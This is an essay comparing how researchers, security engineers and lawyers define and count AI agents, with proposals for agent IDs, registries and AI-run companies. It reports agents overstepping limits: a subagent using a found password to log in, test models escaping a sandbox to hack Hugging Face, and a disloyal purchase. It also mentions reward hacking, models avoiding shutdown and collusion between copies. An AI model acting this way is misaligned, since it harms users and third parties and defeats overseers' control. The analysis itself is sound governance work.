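The owner could choose more precisely if the log recorded all of these, but Flanagan warns about the loss of privacy. An agent's requests can reveal more than a person's browsing does. Someone might ask for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs to know all of that, but if every subagent carried an identifier that led back to the same person, several companies could combine what each of them knew. A data broker could also use the same record that would help a court or an engineer investigate the boiler login.

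### What an agent can do and what it may do

Both communities care about who controls an action. Sutton and Barto draw the agent's boundary where its control ends, and security engineers want to know which program can write to a file or log in to an account. Both communities could therefore agree that the assistant and its subagent are separate if the assistant can't determine what the subagent does. They would also want much of the same evidence, such as a record of each request, each action and the program that took it.

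The two fields disagree about what control means. A reinforcement learning researcher is interested in what an agent *can* do, because an agent seeking reward might try any available action. Once the subagent had the database password, logging in was one of its possible actions. A security engineer is interested in what the agent is *allowed* to do, and the subagent had no permission to log in. The engineer would also say that the trouble began earlier, when the subagent read the password. Sutton and Barto draw their line without regard to what an agent knows, but a security engineer has to control reading as well as writing.

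Because of this difference, a security engineer may count more agents than a machine learning researcher does, or fewer. If a company runs a thousand copies of the price-checking program, each with its own key, the engineer can shut them down separately and so counts a thousand agents, while a researcher who plans to retrain their shared model may count one. If two different models share a key, the researcher counts two agents because the models behave differently, but the database treats them as one.

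An engineer who relies on permissions alone could also overestimate how independent two agents are. Companies sometimes use one AI system to check another's work. If both are copies of the same model, they may make the same mistakes even if they have separate keys and neither can change the other's files. They may also cooperate without exchanging a message, because each can predict what the other will do. Kulveit compares this to holding a toothpick in each hand and trying to make them fence. A real fight is hard to stage because the same brain controls both hands.

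## Where does the law draw the line, and how do the three answers compare?

Machine learning researchers and security engineers both look for an agent in the software. The researchers look at how it chooses actions, and the engineers look at what it has permission to do. The common law, which judges in countries such as the United States and England have built up case by case, starts from a relationship between people. People are easy to tell apart, so lawyers have detailed rules about what an agent may do and hardly any about where one agent ends and the next begins.

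### What does a human agent agree to?

The standard summary of US agency law is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. Under its definition, the principal and the agent must both agree to the arrangement, the agent must act on the principal's behalf, and the principal must have the right to control the agent. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), Desai, who teaches law, and Riedl, who teaches computer science, compare these requirements with how computer scientists think about agents.

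Nobody can control an agent's every move, because nobody can give complete instructions. In one example, a manager hands an assistant a document and says that it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. The manager, who is the principal, probably has to accept the assistant's choice. An agent's authority includes what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want, and the manager had stressed urgency without mentioning cost.

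*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives a version in which the manager sets a $100 limit. An assistant who still spent $150 might have to pay the extra $50. Assistants who stay within their authority can claim back their expenses and any legal costs the job brings them.

An agent also owes the principal loyalty. An agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000 can't bill the principal $10,000 and keep the difference. In theory, this duty saves the principal from having to list every way an agent might cheat.

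The law also protects the people an agent deals with. A seller wants to know whether the buyer can pay. If the agent conceals the principal's name, or that there is a principal at all, the agent becomes a party to the contract and may have to pay for the goods personally. This gives agents a good reason to say whom they work for.

Software meets some of these requirements better than others. A program can act for its user in the everyday sense, and the user can usually give it instructions or stop it. But it can't agree to the arrangement. Desai and Riedl also point out that agency law relies on penalties, which a program doesn't fear as a person would. The subagent in the boiler story couldn't have turned down the job, and it doesn't have $50 to lose. When American drafters borrowed the word for "electronic agents" in 1999, they treated the software as a tool.

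It sometimes suits a company to say that its software is a separate party. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. When the customer claimed it, the airline suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024. If it had accepted the airline's boundary, the customer's claim would have been against the chatbot, which has no money to pay it.

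### What has computer science left out?

Incomplete instructions are as much a problem for computer scientists as for lawyers. An engineer who tells a self-driving car to be safe hasn't said how safe, and the car could comply by never leaving the garage. Lawyers deal with this gap through implied authority, as in the courier example. Computer scientists use *value alignment*, which means getting a system to act according to human values even where its instructions don't say what to do. Developers commonly train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

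Riedl and Desai think these aims leave out loyalty. For example, a user might want an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys the $450 one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets what they asked for and may never hear about the lower price. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty.

One could object that a truly helpful or honest assistant would have mentioned the lower price. Riedl and Desai in effect want developers to make this explicit by including loyalty, and openness towards third parties, in what they mean by "honest" and "harmless". The example still supports treating loyalty separately, because the conflict involves the company behind the agent, and a test of whether the agent followed the user's instructions would miss it.

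The standard theory of agents in computer science doesn't deal with third parties either. To a reinforcement learning researcher, a boiler seller is part of the agent's environment, like the battery in Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot. The theory doesn't represent the seller's interest in knowing who will pay.

Desai and Riedl nevertheless think software engineers can protect sellers better than agency law does. Programs exchange information through application programming interfaces (APIs), which specify what one program must send to get a particular response from another. A shop's API could reject any order that didn't identify the buyer and state a spending limit. A dishonest human agent might get away with not mentioning the principal, but a program that left the field blank would get an error message.

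This is a good solution for shops, which can choose their terms for accepting orders, but it offers less protection against trespass. The trade database in the boiler story also had a way to check users' identities, and the subagent got in because the password it used was correct.

### Is it enough to find a human?

Where the law draws the line depends on whether a court needs only to tie an AI's act to a human, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, or also to tell AI agents apart by their goals, which they call thick identity.

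Thin identity resembles banks' checks on their customers. It is harder than it sounds, because anyone who runs AI agents could be sued and so has a reason to stay hard to trace, even if they mean no harm. As Arbel and colleagues point out, starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing someone's identity or setting up a shell company.

Thin identity would be enough for Jack Balkin, who wants the law to focus on human responsibility. Desai and Riedl are closer to Balkin, since they regard AI agents as tools and warn against treating them like human agents. This view still leaves lawyers with work to do. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) argues that serious gaps remain in liability for what agents do, especially for the developers of the underlying models.

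Arbel and colleagues reply that the responsible human may be abroad, bankrupt or dead, or may be unable to watch everything an agent does. They compare the owner to Wal-Mart and the agent to an employee who murders people. Courts can hold Wal-Mart liable if its managers encouraged the crime or could easily have prevented it. But it would be perverse if the employee faced no consequences, since the employee knew about the plan and could have prevented the murders by not committing them.

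The comparison works only if software responds to legal penalties, and the two groups of scholars disagree about whether it does. Desai and Riedl think that agency law's ways of disciplining people don't work on programs. Arbel and colleagues argue that agents already change their plans when they meet obstacles and costs, and that a fine is one more cost. They say the agent must have goals that the fine would set back and must find out about the fine, but it doesn't have to be conscious. They have built an online simulation in which language models face changing legal incentives, and they invite sceptics to try it.

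A simulation like this can show that a model takes a penalty into account when it knows about one, but not that penalties would deter a subagent that will have shut down long before any court meets. Defenders of Balkin's view could also reply to the Wal-Mart example that owners who can't foresee what an agent will do can still decide whether to use it, how much access to give it and how much insurance to buy, and that the threat of liability affects all of those decisions.

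Arbel and colleagues want penalties to fall on the right agent, so they adapt John Locke's idea that thoughts and desires belong to one person if they work together in the right way. In practice, a court would group software that behaves as though it were pursuing the same goals.

They acknowledge that behaviour can mislead. Two instances may act alike while pursuing different goals, or act differently while pursuing the same one. An agent can also change piece by piece. A developer might update its weights one month and its instructions the next, until nothing of the original is left, and there may be no obvious point when it became a different agent.

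AI companies already face a version of this problem. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because some models act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues observe that this will reassure a model only if the weights are what it wants to preserve. If each conversation has its own goals, the promise may not reassure any of them much, just as someone who dreams of climbing Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it instead.

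Their own solution is a new type of company, owned by humans and run by AI agents, which they also describe in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. It would give agents with different goals a reason to stay separate. That would spare judges much of the sorting, but proposing it means conceding that judges couldn't do the sorting well.

### How do current rules define an agent?

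Regulators have mostly avoided these questions. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, doesn't define an agent. It regulates AI models and AI systems, and a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The boiler assistant's model and scaffold would form a system, but the Act doesn't specify whether the subagent belongs to that system or forms another.

The Act's main duties fall on the provider, who puts a system on the market, and the deployer, who uses it for work. A householder who uses the assistant at home is neither. Assigning these duties doesn't require anyone to count agents as long as it is clear which company provided which system. Assigning them gets harder when one company's assistant brings in another company's subagent in the middle of a job.

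In the UK, the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. In March 2026 the forum described agentic AI as a shift from a tool to "an agent that acts on behalf of users". According to the law firm Ashurst, the forum's scale of autonomy runs from "tool" through "assistant" and "operator" to "collaborator" and "autonomous actor", and the last two are still largely theoretical. In April 2026, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026), the forum warned that autonomous systems were blurring liability, consent and users' control.

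The regulators responded with a joint statement on 30 October, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), explaining how existing rules apply to "personal AI agents". Meta launched such an agent, Muse, in the UK the following month. The Competition and Markets Authority said in its *CMA statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that the same consumer law applies to Muse as to any other product. Companies mustn't mislead customers or leave out key information, and their terms must be fair. DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* reports a CMA official's view that businesses remain responsible for "what their AI agents say and do".

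The word "their" is easy to apply to a shop's chatbot but harder to apply to a personal agent, which one company supplies and a customer uses to deal with others. If Muse bought the $450 item because Meta had a deal with the seller, the customer might complain that Meta had left out key information. Such a complaint could address much of Riedl and Desai's loyalty problem without any claim that Muse is an agent in the legal sense. But if Muse misled the seller, consumer law would help less, because it mainly protects the customer.

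China has gone further towards treating agents as a category of their own. In May 2026 its internet regulator, economic planning commission and industry ministry issued opinions on how companies should develop and use agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). In Sinocism's translation, the opinions define agents as intelligent systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, gives phone assistants and agents that run in the cloud as examples in its answers to reporters' questions, *《智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见》答记者问* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* interprets the opinions as the first sign that China will govern agents in their own right, rather than as one more use of language models.

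The Chinese definition depends on what a system can do, while the British description also includes whom it works for. A program that pursued goals on nobody's behalf would fit only the Chinese definition. Neither wording covers whether an assistant and its subagent are one agent or two, and a regulator could enforce either for years before that question arose.

The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer has compared China's opinions on agentic AI with documents from other governments and organisations. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China's Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026), the documents share words such as "autonomy", "oversight" and "accountability" but use them for different purposes. The EU wants to protect fundamental rights, Singapore wants honest markets, an advisory from Australia and its intelligence partners is about cybersecurity,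 and China wants socialist modernisation under the party and the state.

It would be surprising if documents as different as a cybersecurity advisory and a continental development strategy had the same purpose. Backer also suggests at the end of the abstract that the working text of these documents may differ less than their rhetoric, which fits poorly with the earlier claim that shared words hide sharp differences in practice. The size of the sample is uncertain too, because Backer refers to thirteen instruments but names sixteen, including China's.

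### How many agents were on the home network?

Arbel and colleagues' story about the home network provides a way to compare the boundaries. In the story, somebody's agent ends up using a defence contractor's network. The original assistant and its seventeen copies are all Claudes, the service they consult runs on GPT-7, and the small open-source agents run on Qwen. Alexa, which manages the house, coordinates with them, and a mapping service called MeshBoost supplies information. The unclaimed agent in the log is also a Claude.

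Some numbers are missing, so the count below assumes fifteen Qwen agents, as in one of the article's variations, and one running program each for GPT-7, Alexa and MeshBoost. The unclaimed Claude is a separate instance with the same weights as the other eighteen. The eighteen Claudes and the Qwen agents all use the householder's account, and everything else has its own login.

| Count by | Agents | What the count is good for | What it misses |
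|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 5 | Retraining or withdrawing a faulty model | Strangers' copies run on the same weights |
| Running instance | 37 | Reconstructing events and stopping copies that are still running | Which copies were working together |
| Credential | 5 | Cutting off access | Which of the programs behind a shared account acted |
| Goal | 1, or at least 2 if some were working for a criminal | Predicting cooperation and aiming penalties | Nobody can read a goal directly from a log |
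| Responsible person | 1 to 6 | Compensation and prosecution | Why the software did it |

The last figure depends on the law. A court might treat everything as done for the householder. It might also consider the four companies that ran Claude, GPT-7, Alexa and MeshBoost, and whoever was using the unclaimed Claude.

A researcher who counts weights and an engineer who counts credentials would both report five agents, and could easily think they agreed. But the researcher groups the unclaimed Claude with the other eighteen, while the engineer groups those eighteen with the Qwen agents and counts the unclaimed one separately. If they each shut down "the agent responsible", they would shut down different programs.

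Counting by goal gives the least certain answer. In Arbel and colleagues' variation, a criminal has tampered with GPT-7 and used it to start the fifteen Qwen agents, which lay a trap for an innocent Claude. The log might look much the same as in the version where everyone wants a faster connection. Counting by weights has a smaller problem of the same kind. The real Alexa uses a customised version of Claude, so someone has to decide how much customisation makes a different model.

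Most of these counts could come from one good log. If it had a line for each running instance, listing its weights, its credential and who started it, an engineer could sort the same 37 lines by any of the three. A lawyer could follow the chain of requests back towards a person, although the log wouldn't settle who was legally responsible. But no extra column could reliably record an agent's goal.

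Judging by the table, the disagreement also doesn't simply follow professional lines. Lawyers who share Balkin's view need the last row and can ignore the one above it. Arbel and colleagues need the count by goal, which brings them closer to machine learning researchers who want to predict how agents will behave. The contractor's own security staff may not need any of the counts, because in the story the agents got in with a default password, and changing it would have blocked that route for all 37.

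### One attack, several descriptions

In July 2026 Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, announced that "an autonomous AI agent system" had carried out an attack on it from beginning to end (*OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Hugging Face didn't say whose system it was. The following week OpenAI disclosed that the attack had come from one of its own tests.

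According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could hack. It ran them in an environment cut off from the internet and turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect their full abilities. The models got round the isolation and broke into both OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

Accounts differed on whether the attacker was one agent or several. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) described a single agent. A security news site ran the headline *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*. OpenAI described two models "harnessed as agents" that had unexpectedly begun to communicate with one another. These descriptions needn't conflict. Hugging Face was defending itself against one attack and could call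 whatever was behind it one system. OpenAI had to know which models were involved, because the research model had driven most of the intrusion and a remedy aimed only at GPT-5.6 Sol would have missed the main cause.

OpenAI itself drew more than one boundary. In the security part of its report, it warns that attackers may start using "agent collectives", and it plans tighter network restrictions and better monitoring. In the alignment part, it connects the attack with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, and it plans changes to how it trains and audits models. Network restrictions apply to whatever is running on the network, while retraining applies to a set of weights. The company needed both, and it could plan them without deciding how many agents there had been.

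The word "rogue" caused more disagreement than the number. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, as saying that the agent had done what it was asked and had cheated to do it. OpenAI similarly calls the break-in an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. This matters for thick identity because the models don't seem to have had any goal beyond completing the task OpenAI gave them, which makes OpenAI the obvious party to deter. Arbel and colleagues could answer that OpenAI hadn't chosen the break-in as a way to complete the task, and that this is the gap between owners and agents that worries them.

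In September the journalist Benedict Collins (2026) reported another incident in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. The headline called it a hijacking, as it would look to the people who ran the forum. OpenAI called it a "misalignment", which places the problem in the model.

OpenAI also says that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Whether that should reassure customers depends partly on where the agent boundary is drawn. If safeguards are part of an agent, the agents in the test were different from the ones customers use. If an agent is its weights, a customer could be using one of the attackers with more supervision.

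Under the UK approach, regulators would hold the company responsible, although the consumer law that the CMA enforces isn't designed for break-ins between businesses. California's SB 53 comes closer to covering this case. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not escape, so the exception may not apply, but a regulator would still have to decide whether the models had deceived anyone.

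The EU AI Act is hard to apply here for a different reason. It generally exempts research and testing done before a model or system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI had planned an isolated test, but its models extended it into the real world without permission.

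## Which shared definitions are being built, and could they hold?

OpenAI could respond to the Hugging Face attack without counting the agents involved, because it had run all of them itself. A shop or a court that deals with a stranger's agent can't inspect its workings and has to rely on some outward mark. Researchers, standards bodies and governments are now designing such marks. Most of the designs give an agent a number, a key or a legal form rather than defining it in the abstract, much as the CVE list numbers software flaws without a universally accepted definition of a flaw.

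### An ID for each conversation

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system. It compares this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which lets an inspector look up the history of one Boeing 747 as well as facts about all 747s. In the ID "boiler-assistant-3:48213", for example, the part before the colon would identify the version of the assistant, and the part after it would identify the instance. The ID could also link to information such as past incidents, test results and the IDs of any agents the instance had started.

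Chan and colleagues define an instance as roughly one user's conversation with a system. If the user asks for another answer to the same question, that answer starts a new instance, because the two versions of the conversation can develop separately. A saved conversation keeps its ID when the user reopens it, so its past incidents stay linked to it. If a developer trains the system further, the part of the ID before the colon changes. An engineer can apply these rules without a theory of agency.

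The rules also allow the same system to be treated as one agent or two. When a company's software combines several instances into a larger system, that system gets its own ID, which links to the IDs of its parts. The boiler assistant, its subagent and the pair together could each have an ID, and each community could use whichever it needed.

The company that runs a system would issue the IDs and keep the records, but it won't always have enough information to do this well. If a user connects two companies' models with software on a home computer, both companies may be unaware of the combination. A user can also break the link between two instances by copying text from one conversation into another. Someone who runs an open model at home has no company to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest that an automated service could issue one, much as Let's Encrypt issues the certificates that secure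 websites.

A shop that receives an ID also has to know that it belongs to the agent presenting it, since a scammer could copy one from another user's assistant. Even a genuine ID may link to outdated information. For example, by April 2024 OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the model and its safety testing. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend only limited experiments. Banks could ask for IDs when agents make large payments, for instance, and other services could let in agents without IDs but slow them down.

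Many current schemes do not identify individual conversations. According to Otsuka and colleagues, standards groups mostly treat AI agents as running programs rather than users, because agents have no face or fingerprint to check. Under Google's A2A protocol for communication between agents, an agent publishes an "Agent Card" at a standard web address, listing its name, skills and login requirements. One card could cover thousands of conversations. "Instance" can thus mean a conversation in one scheme and a running program in another. Engineers discussed a similar confusion at IETF 127.

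An organisation can also give its agents verifiable credentials without waiting for a law. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this, but points out that it depends on public infrastructure. Other people can check the credentials only if someone runs the registries and verification services.

### What has NIST decided?

The US standards agency's February 2026 concept paper consists mostly of questions. In it, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to show how organisations could apply existing identity standards to AI agents, and invited comments until 2 April. They asked what information an agent's identity should include, how to limit its access when nobody can predict what it will need to do, and how to tie its actions to a human's approval. Most of their questions were ones a security engineer would ask. A court could use a record of a human's approval, but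 they didn't ask who should pay when an agent goes beyond what was approved.

The project would draw on standards that engineers already use. OAuth would control what an agent may do, and SPIFFE, a system for identifying workloads, could show which program is running. SCIM, a standard for managing accounts, could set up an agent's access to several systems and remove it when the work is done. NIST planned to test these standards together in its laboratories and publish a practical guide.

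In the paper's diagrams, the agent is in effect the scaffold and the model is outside it, which many machine learning researchers would find odd. The agent fetches tools and data for a separate "reasoning model", such as an LLM, and the two exchange messages until the job is finished. This boundary suits an engineer because the scaffold holds the credentials. But it also means a company could replace the model, and so change most of the agent's behaviour, without changing the agent's identity.

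The project would also begin with agents inside an organisation, where engineers can watch both the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues left external agents from untrusted sources for a possible later stage. In the boiler story, the second company's subagent would be one of these external agents to the trade database, so the first stage wouldn't cover the login.

In the same month, NIST launched a wider programme, the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three aims as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST promised guidelines and other results "in the coming months".

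Companies haven't waited for NIST's guidelines. In October, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) still described NIST as having "opened work" on agent identity, and reported that vendors increasingly issue their own identifiers, each in its own format. Security companies likewise used their own identifiers for software flaws before the CVE list.

### Who has to register?

Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, who study the economics of AI agents, propose registering them. The register would be an official list, like the register of companies, where a shop or a court could look up an agent. Legislators could require agents to be registered before they sign contracts or handle money. The register's designers would have to decide what gets an entry.

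China has gone furthest in building such lists. In June 2026 its market regulator published national standards for connecting agents, with a common framework for managing their identities (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, began testing an identity network in Beijing and then Xiamen. At the Xiamen launch, one of its researchers said people need to know who an agent is, whom it represents, what it can do and who is responsible if something goes wrong (Xiamen Daily, September). By October the institute had invited companies, universities and developers to connect their own agents (Securities Times).

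A separate Chinese system has a more unusual design. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe it from the inside, since they work for organisations that include its builders. They planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026. The system works in four steps:

1. A person proves their identity once to the Ministry of Public Security, which includes a face check.
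2. The ministry gives the State Information Center, another government body, a reference number for that person but no name.
3. The person links each new agent to this record. The agent has its own secret key, and the center records the matching public key.
4. When a shop asks, the agent produces a signed proof that a verified person stands behind it. The shop doesn't learn who.

Neither the center nor the ministry can trace an agent alone, so a legal authority has to get the reference number from the center and then the name from the ministry.

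The system has a large gap where agent boundaries are hardest to draw. Subagents that use the same connection software as their parent also share its key, so their signatures look identical. An investigator could trace an order to the boiler assistant and its subagents as a group, but couldn't tell which of them placed it. He and colleagues list this as a limitation, and also acknowledge that a wrongdoer could find someone else to register an agent in their place.

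Registration in this system is voluntary, although pressure to register will grow as more services ask for proof of it. Arbel and colleagues think a voluntary register would fail. People harmed by an agent may have had no chance to check its registration, like a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. Some agents will present false credentials, some buyers and sellers both want secrecy, and some businesses would rather not ask. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents to show their credentials in significant transactions and businesses to check them. They also consider a lighter version covering only risky fields such as finance and healthcare.

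### A company run by software

Arbel and colleagues' register would list the human-owned, AI-run companies they propose, called *algorithmic corporations* or A-corps. Like an ordinary company, an A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its owners would normally risk only what they had invested, though courts could make them pay more in cases such as fraud.

An ordinary company acts through people, and a court can ask whether an employee had authority to sign a contract, whereas an A-corp would act through a digital certificate. The AI managing the A-corp would hold a master key and could use it to issue tokens, which are limited permissions for other AIs. One token might let its holder inspect network settings but not change them, while another might allow purchases of up to $100. A seller's computer would check the token's signature against the public register and check whether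 the token covers the order.

Legally, the A-corp has acted if the token is valid and has done nothing if there is no valid certificate, so a judge never has to count the AIs inside it. The A-corp can't argue later that a subagent misunderstood its instructions, because the law doesn't recognise the subagent as a separate agent.

Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to develop coherent goals, which would provide the "thick" identity needed to aim legal penalties at the right agent. They reason that an AI needs resources, above all computing power, to achieve almost anything. If A-corps own those resources, an AI that holds a master key has a strong reason not to share it with an AI that has different goals.

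They imagine two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy controls the A-corp. It might let the Copenhagen copy compare taxi fares, but wouldn't let it buy flights until it was confident that they both wanted the same thing. Some of the AIs managing A-corps will misjudge this, and their A-corps will waste money on conflicting projects and go bankrupt. The A-corps that survive will mostly be those whose AIs work towards the same ends.

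This prediction is about a kind of company that doesn't yet exist, and it has a weakness that Arbel and colleagues partly concede in a footnote. The AI managers have a reason to protect the A-corp's money only if they can expect to use it for their own goals, but a human owner who disagrees with those goals can take the money out and close the company. Arbel and colleagues reply that an owner might let successful AIs spend some of it, as a kind of salary. That could work, but the incentive would then depend on the owner's generosity as well as on competition.

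Bankruptcy is also a slow and crude way to select for good behaviour. It removes A-corps that lose money, so one that breaks the law profitably and avoids detection would survive. An A-corp that causes a disaster on its first day will disappear, but that won't fully compensate victims whose losses exceed its assets. Owners might set up a new A-corp for each risky job to limit what they could lose. Arbel and colleagues think registration fees and the need to fund each company would discourage this.

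The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, whom they cite, would instead ban algorithms from running businesses, arguing that such businesses would mostly be useful for crime. Others worry that an AI might behave well until it had gathered enough resources to stop obeying anyone. Arbel and colleagues answer that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that courts can at least see and confiscate what an A-corp owns. This answer is reasonable for assets that stay inside the A-corp. They also respond to the fear that A-corps will gradually take over the economy, arguing that governments could tax them and voters could restrict them.

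### One purchase, three sets of records

Suppose the user asked the boiler assistant only to compare prices, and the assistant passed this limit on to its subagent. The subagent ordered an £1,800 boiler anyway. If it identified itself to the shop, the three schemes would leave different evidence:

| | What a judge learns | What a security team learns | What a researcher learns |
|---|---|---|---|
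| Instance IDs | Which conversation placed the order, which one started it, and which companies to ask for the user's name | Which instance to block and which others are related to it | Which version of the system was involved, and whether it has done this before |
| A register with shared keys, as in China | Who stands behind the assistant, once both government bodies cooperate | That the assistant or one of its subagents placed the order | Very little, since the key doesn't separate one model from another |
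| An A-corp | Whether the order binds the A-corp | Which token to cancel and who issued it | How the AIs shared out authority |

Only the A-corp would let the judge settle the contract question directly. If the subagent's token covered only price comparisons, the shop's computer would reject the order. If the assistant had carelessly issued a token for purchases of up to £2,000, the A-corp would have to pay for the boiler, whatever the user had wanted. Checking the token is simpler than asking what a human agent reasonably understood, and it favours the seller.

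None of the records would show why the subagent bought the boiler. To find out, the researcher would need the subagent's instructions, its memory and the text it had read. An ID could link to some of these, but they are also what the user would least want strangers to see.

The schemes work best for agents that are meant to be recognised by sellers. They do much worse if the subagent finds the user's card details and fills in the shop's ordinary web form as though it were a person, because it then presents no ID, proof of registration or token. Under the strict rule, the A-corp has bought nothing, and the shop had no reason to check for a certificate. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could ask for an ID from anyone who fails a test designed to tell humans from software, but they note that software keeps getting better at passing such tests.

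Payment companies are working on part of this problem. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol in which the user signs a mandate tied to the contents of a particular order, so a mandate for one boiler won't pay for another. A protocol from OpenAI and Stripe standardises how agents check out, and one from Visa lets merchants verify agents. *Provable Authority* adds a check on total spending. If an assistant has £2,000 and gives ten subagents a limit of £500 each, they could spend £5,000 in total without any of them exceeding its limit. The proposed protocol would reserve the money before each order, so if each order were for £500, it would refuse the fifth.

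### Arguing that an agent is safe

A safety case has to address the boiler purchase before it happens. Some AI safety researchers hope that writing safety cases could become a trading zone between basic science, applied science and governance. Applied scientists would test the system and assemble the argument. Basic scientists would find problems to work on where the argument relied on something nobody understood. Policymakers could require such an argument by law and would need to know what made it acceptable.

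US nuclear regulators expect the designers of a new reactor to show that damage to its core should occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and they publish guidance on acceptable methods and assumptions. Engineers can make that calculation because they understand the physics. AI developers have no comparable theory for calculating how often a subagent will spend money without permission. They can test the subagent many times, but users may put it in situations that nobody tested.

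The developer of the boiler assistant would also have to choose which claim to argue for, and different claims need different boundaries. To argue that the model never buys anything without permission, the developer has to show how it behaves in many scaffolds. If the claim is instead that a purchase can't go through without a code from the user's phone, the system described has to include the bank. Readers have to know which system the evidence covers, but neither argument requires everyone to agree on what an agent is.

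That makes safety cases a promising meeting point, but they have two practical weaknesses. First, the developer writes the argument and may prefer to leave out another company's subagent, so an independent reviewer needs the power to reject a boundary that is too narrow. Second, existing evidence may no longer apply once the other company updates its model. An identifier could reveal the update but couldn't show that the new version was safe. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* therefore keeps one record of who is acting and another of how reliable the agent is.

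### Who would write the rules?

Each of these proposals suits the people who wrote it. NIST's boundary follows credentials, which security engineers manage. The A-corp turns a question about software into one about companies, which lawyers already know how to handle. Both would be less useful to researchers, because a credential or a company can stay the same while the model behind it changes.

Large companies may have more influence than any of these communities. A small shop that wants orders from people's assistants will have to accept whatever protocols the most popular assistants use. HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol, spread in a similar way. Chan and colleagues point out that no central authority enforced it, but browsers began to warn people about sites without it. That pressure made the web safer, and website owners could get certificates from a non-profit. Such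 pressure would be less welcome if the companies that sold the assistants also decided which agents counted as trustworthy.

Governments have their own ambitions. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as one of its goals. The researcher who spoke in Xiamen similarly said that China's network would strengthen the country's ability to make rules. He and his colleagues predict that countries with strong legal protections will refuse to trace agents at the request of countries without them, and that the agent economy will split between the two groups.

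Privacy is a large part of what these countries would disagree about. He and colleagues compare three ways to hold the link between an agent and a person:

- The user keeps it and decides what to reveal, as with the EU's digital identity wallet. A user who refuses can leave a victim with nobody to sue.
- The state keeps it, as in the Chinese system. Shops and platforms learn nothing, but the state can identify anyone by compelling both of its agencies.
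- Several parties each hold part of a cryptographic key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate. This gives the best protection against abuse, but it is hard to run, and the state might appoint all the parties.

The Chinese design protects people from companies much better than it protects them from the government, because the two agencies belong to the same state. The center can also tell that a group of agents belongs to one person, even without knowing that person's name. He and colleagues acknowledge both points and say that such a system shouldn't be used where courts can't restrain the authorities.

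Identifiers carry risks even without a name attached. Chan and colleagues warn that the times and details of an agent's activities may reveal its user, and that companies could rank users and unfairly refuse service to some. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. People may have little choice but to accept these risks if most services come to deal only with agents that have IDs.

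### The case for several definitions

A single definition would make some of this easier, but it would make each community worse at part of its job. A security team that had to treat the assistant and all its subagents as one agent would shut down forty programs to stop one. If a court had to treat them as forty agents, it might let a company blame the one that no longer existed. A researcher studying a faulty model needs to group instances that belong to thousands of unconnected users.

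Having several definitions also lets each change at its own speed. If engineers need a new kind of identifier next year, they could adopt it without asking a legislature to amend its liability rules. If one definition served every purpose, anyone who would lose from a change in one area could block it in all of them. The UN climate convention's definition of "climate change" has similarly outlasted decades of criticism.

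The main argument against this is that companies could choose whichever definition suited them. The assistant's maker might count the subagent as part of its product when advertising what the product can do, and as another company's agent when the user asks for a refund. Lawmakers could limit this by stating in each rule which unit it applies to, such as the conversation, the credential or the registered company, although companies could still argue about unclear cases.

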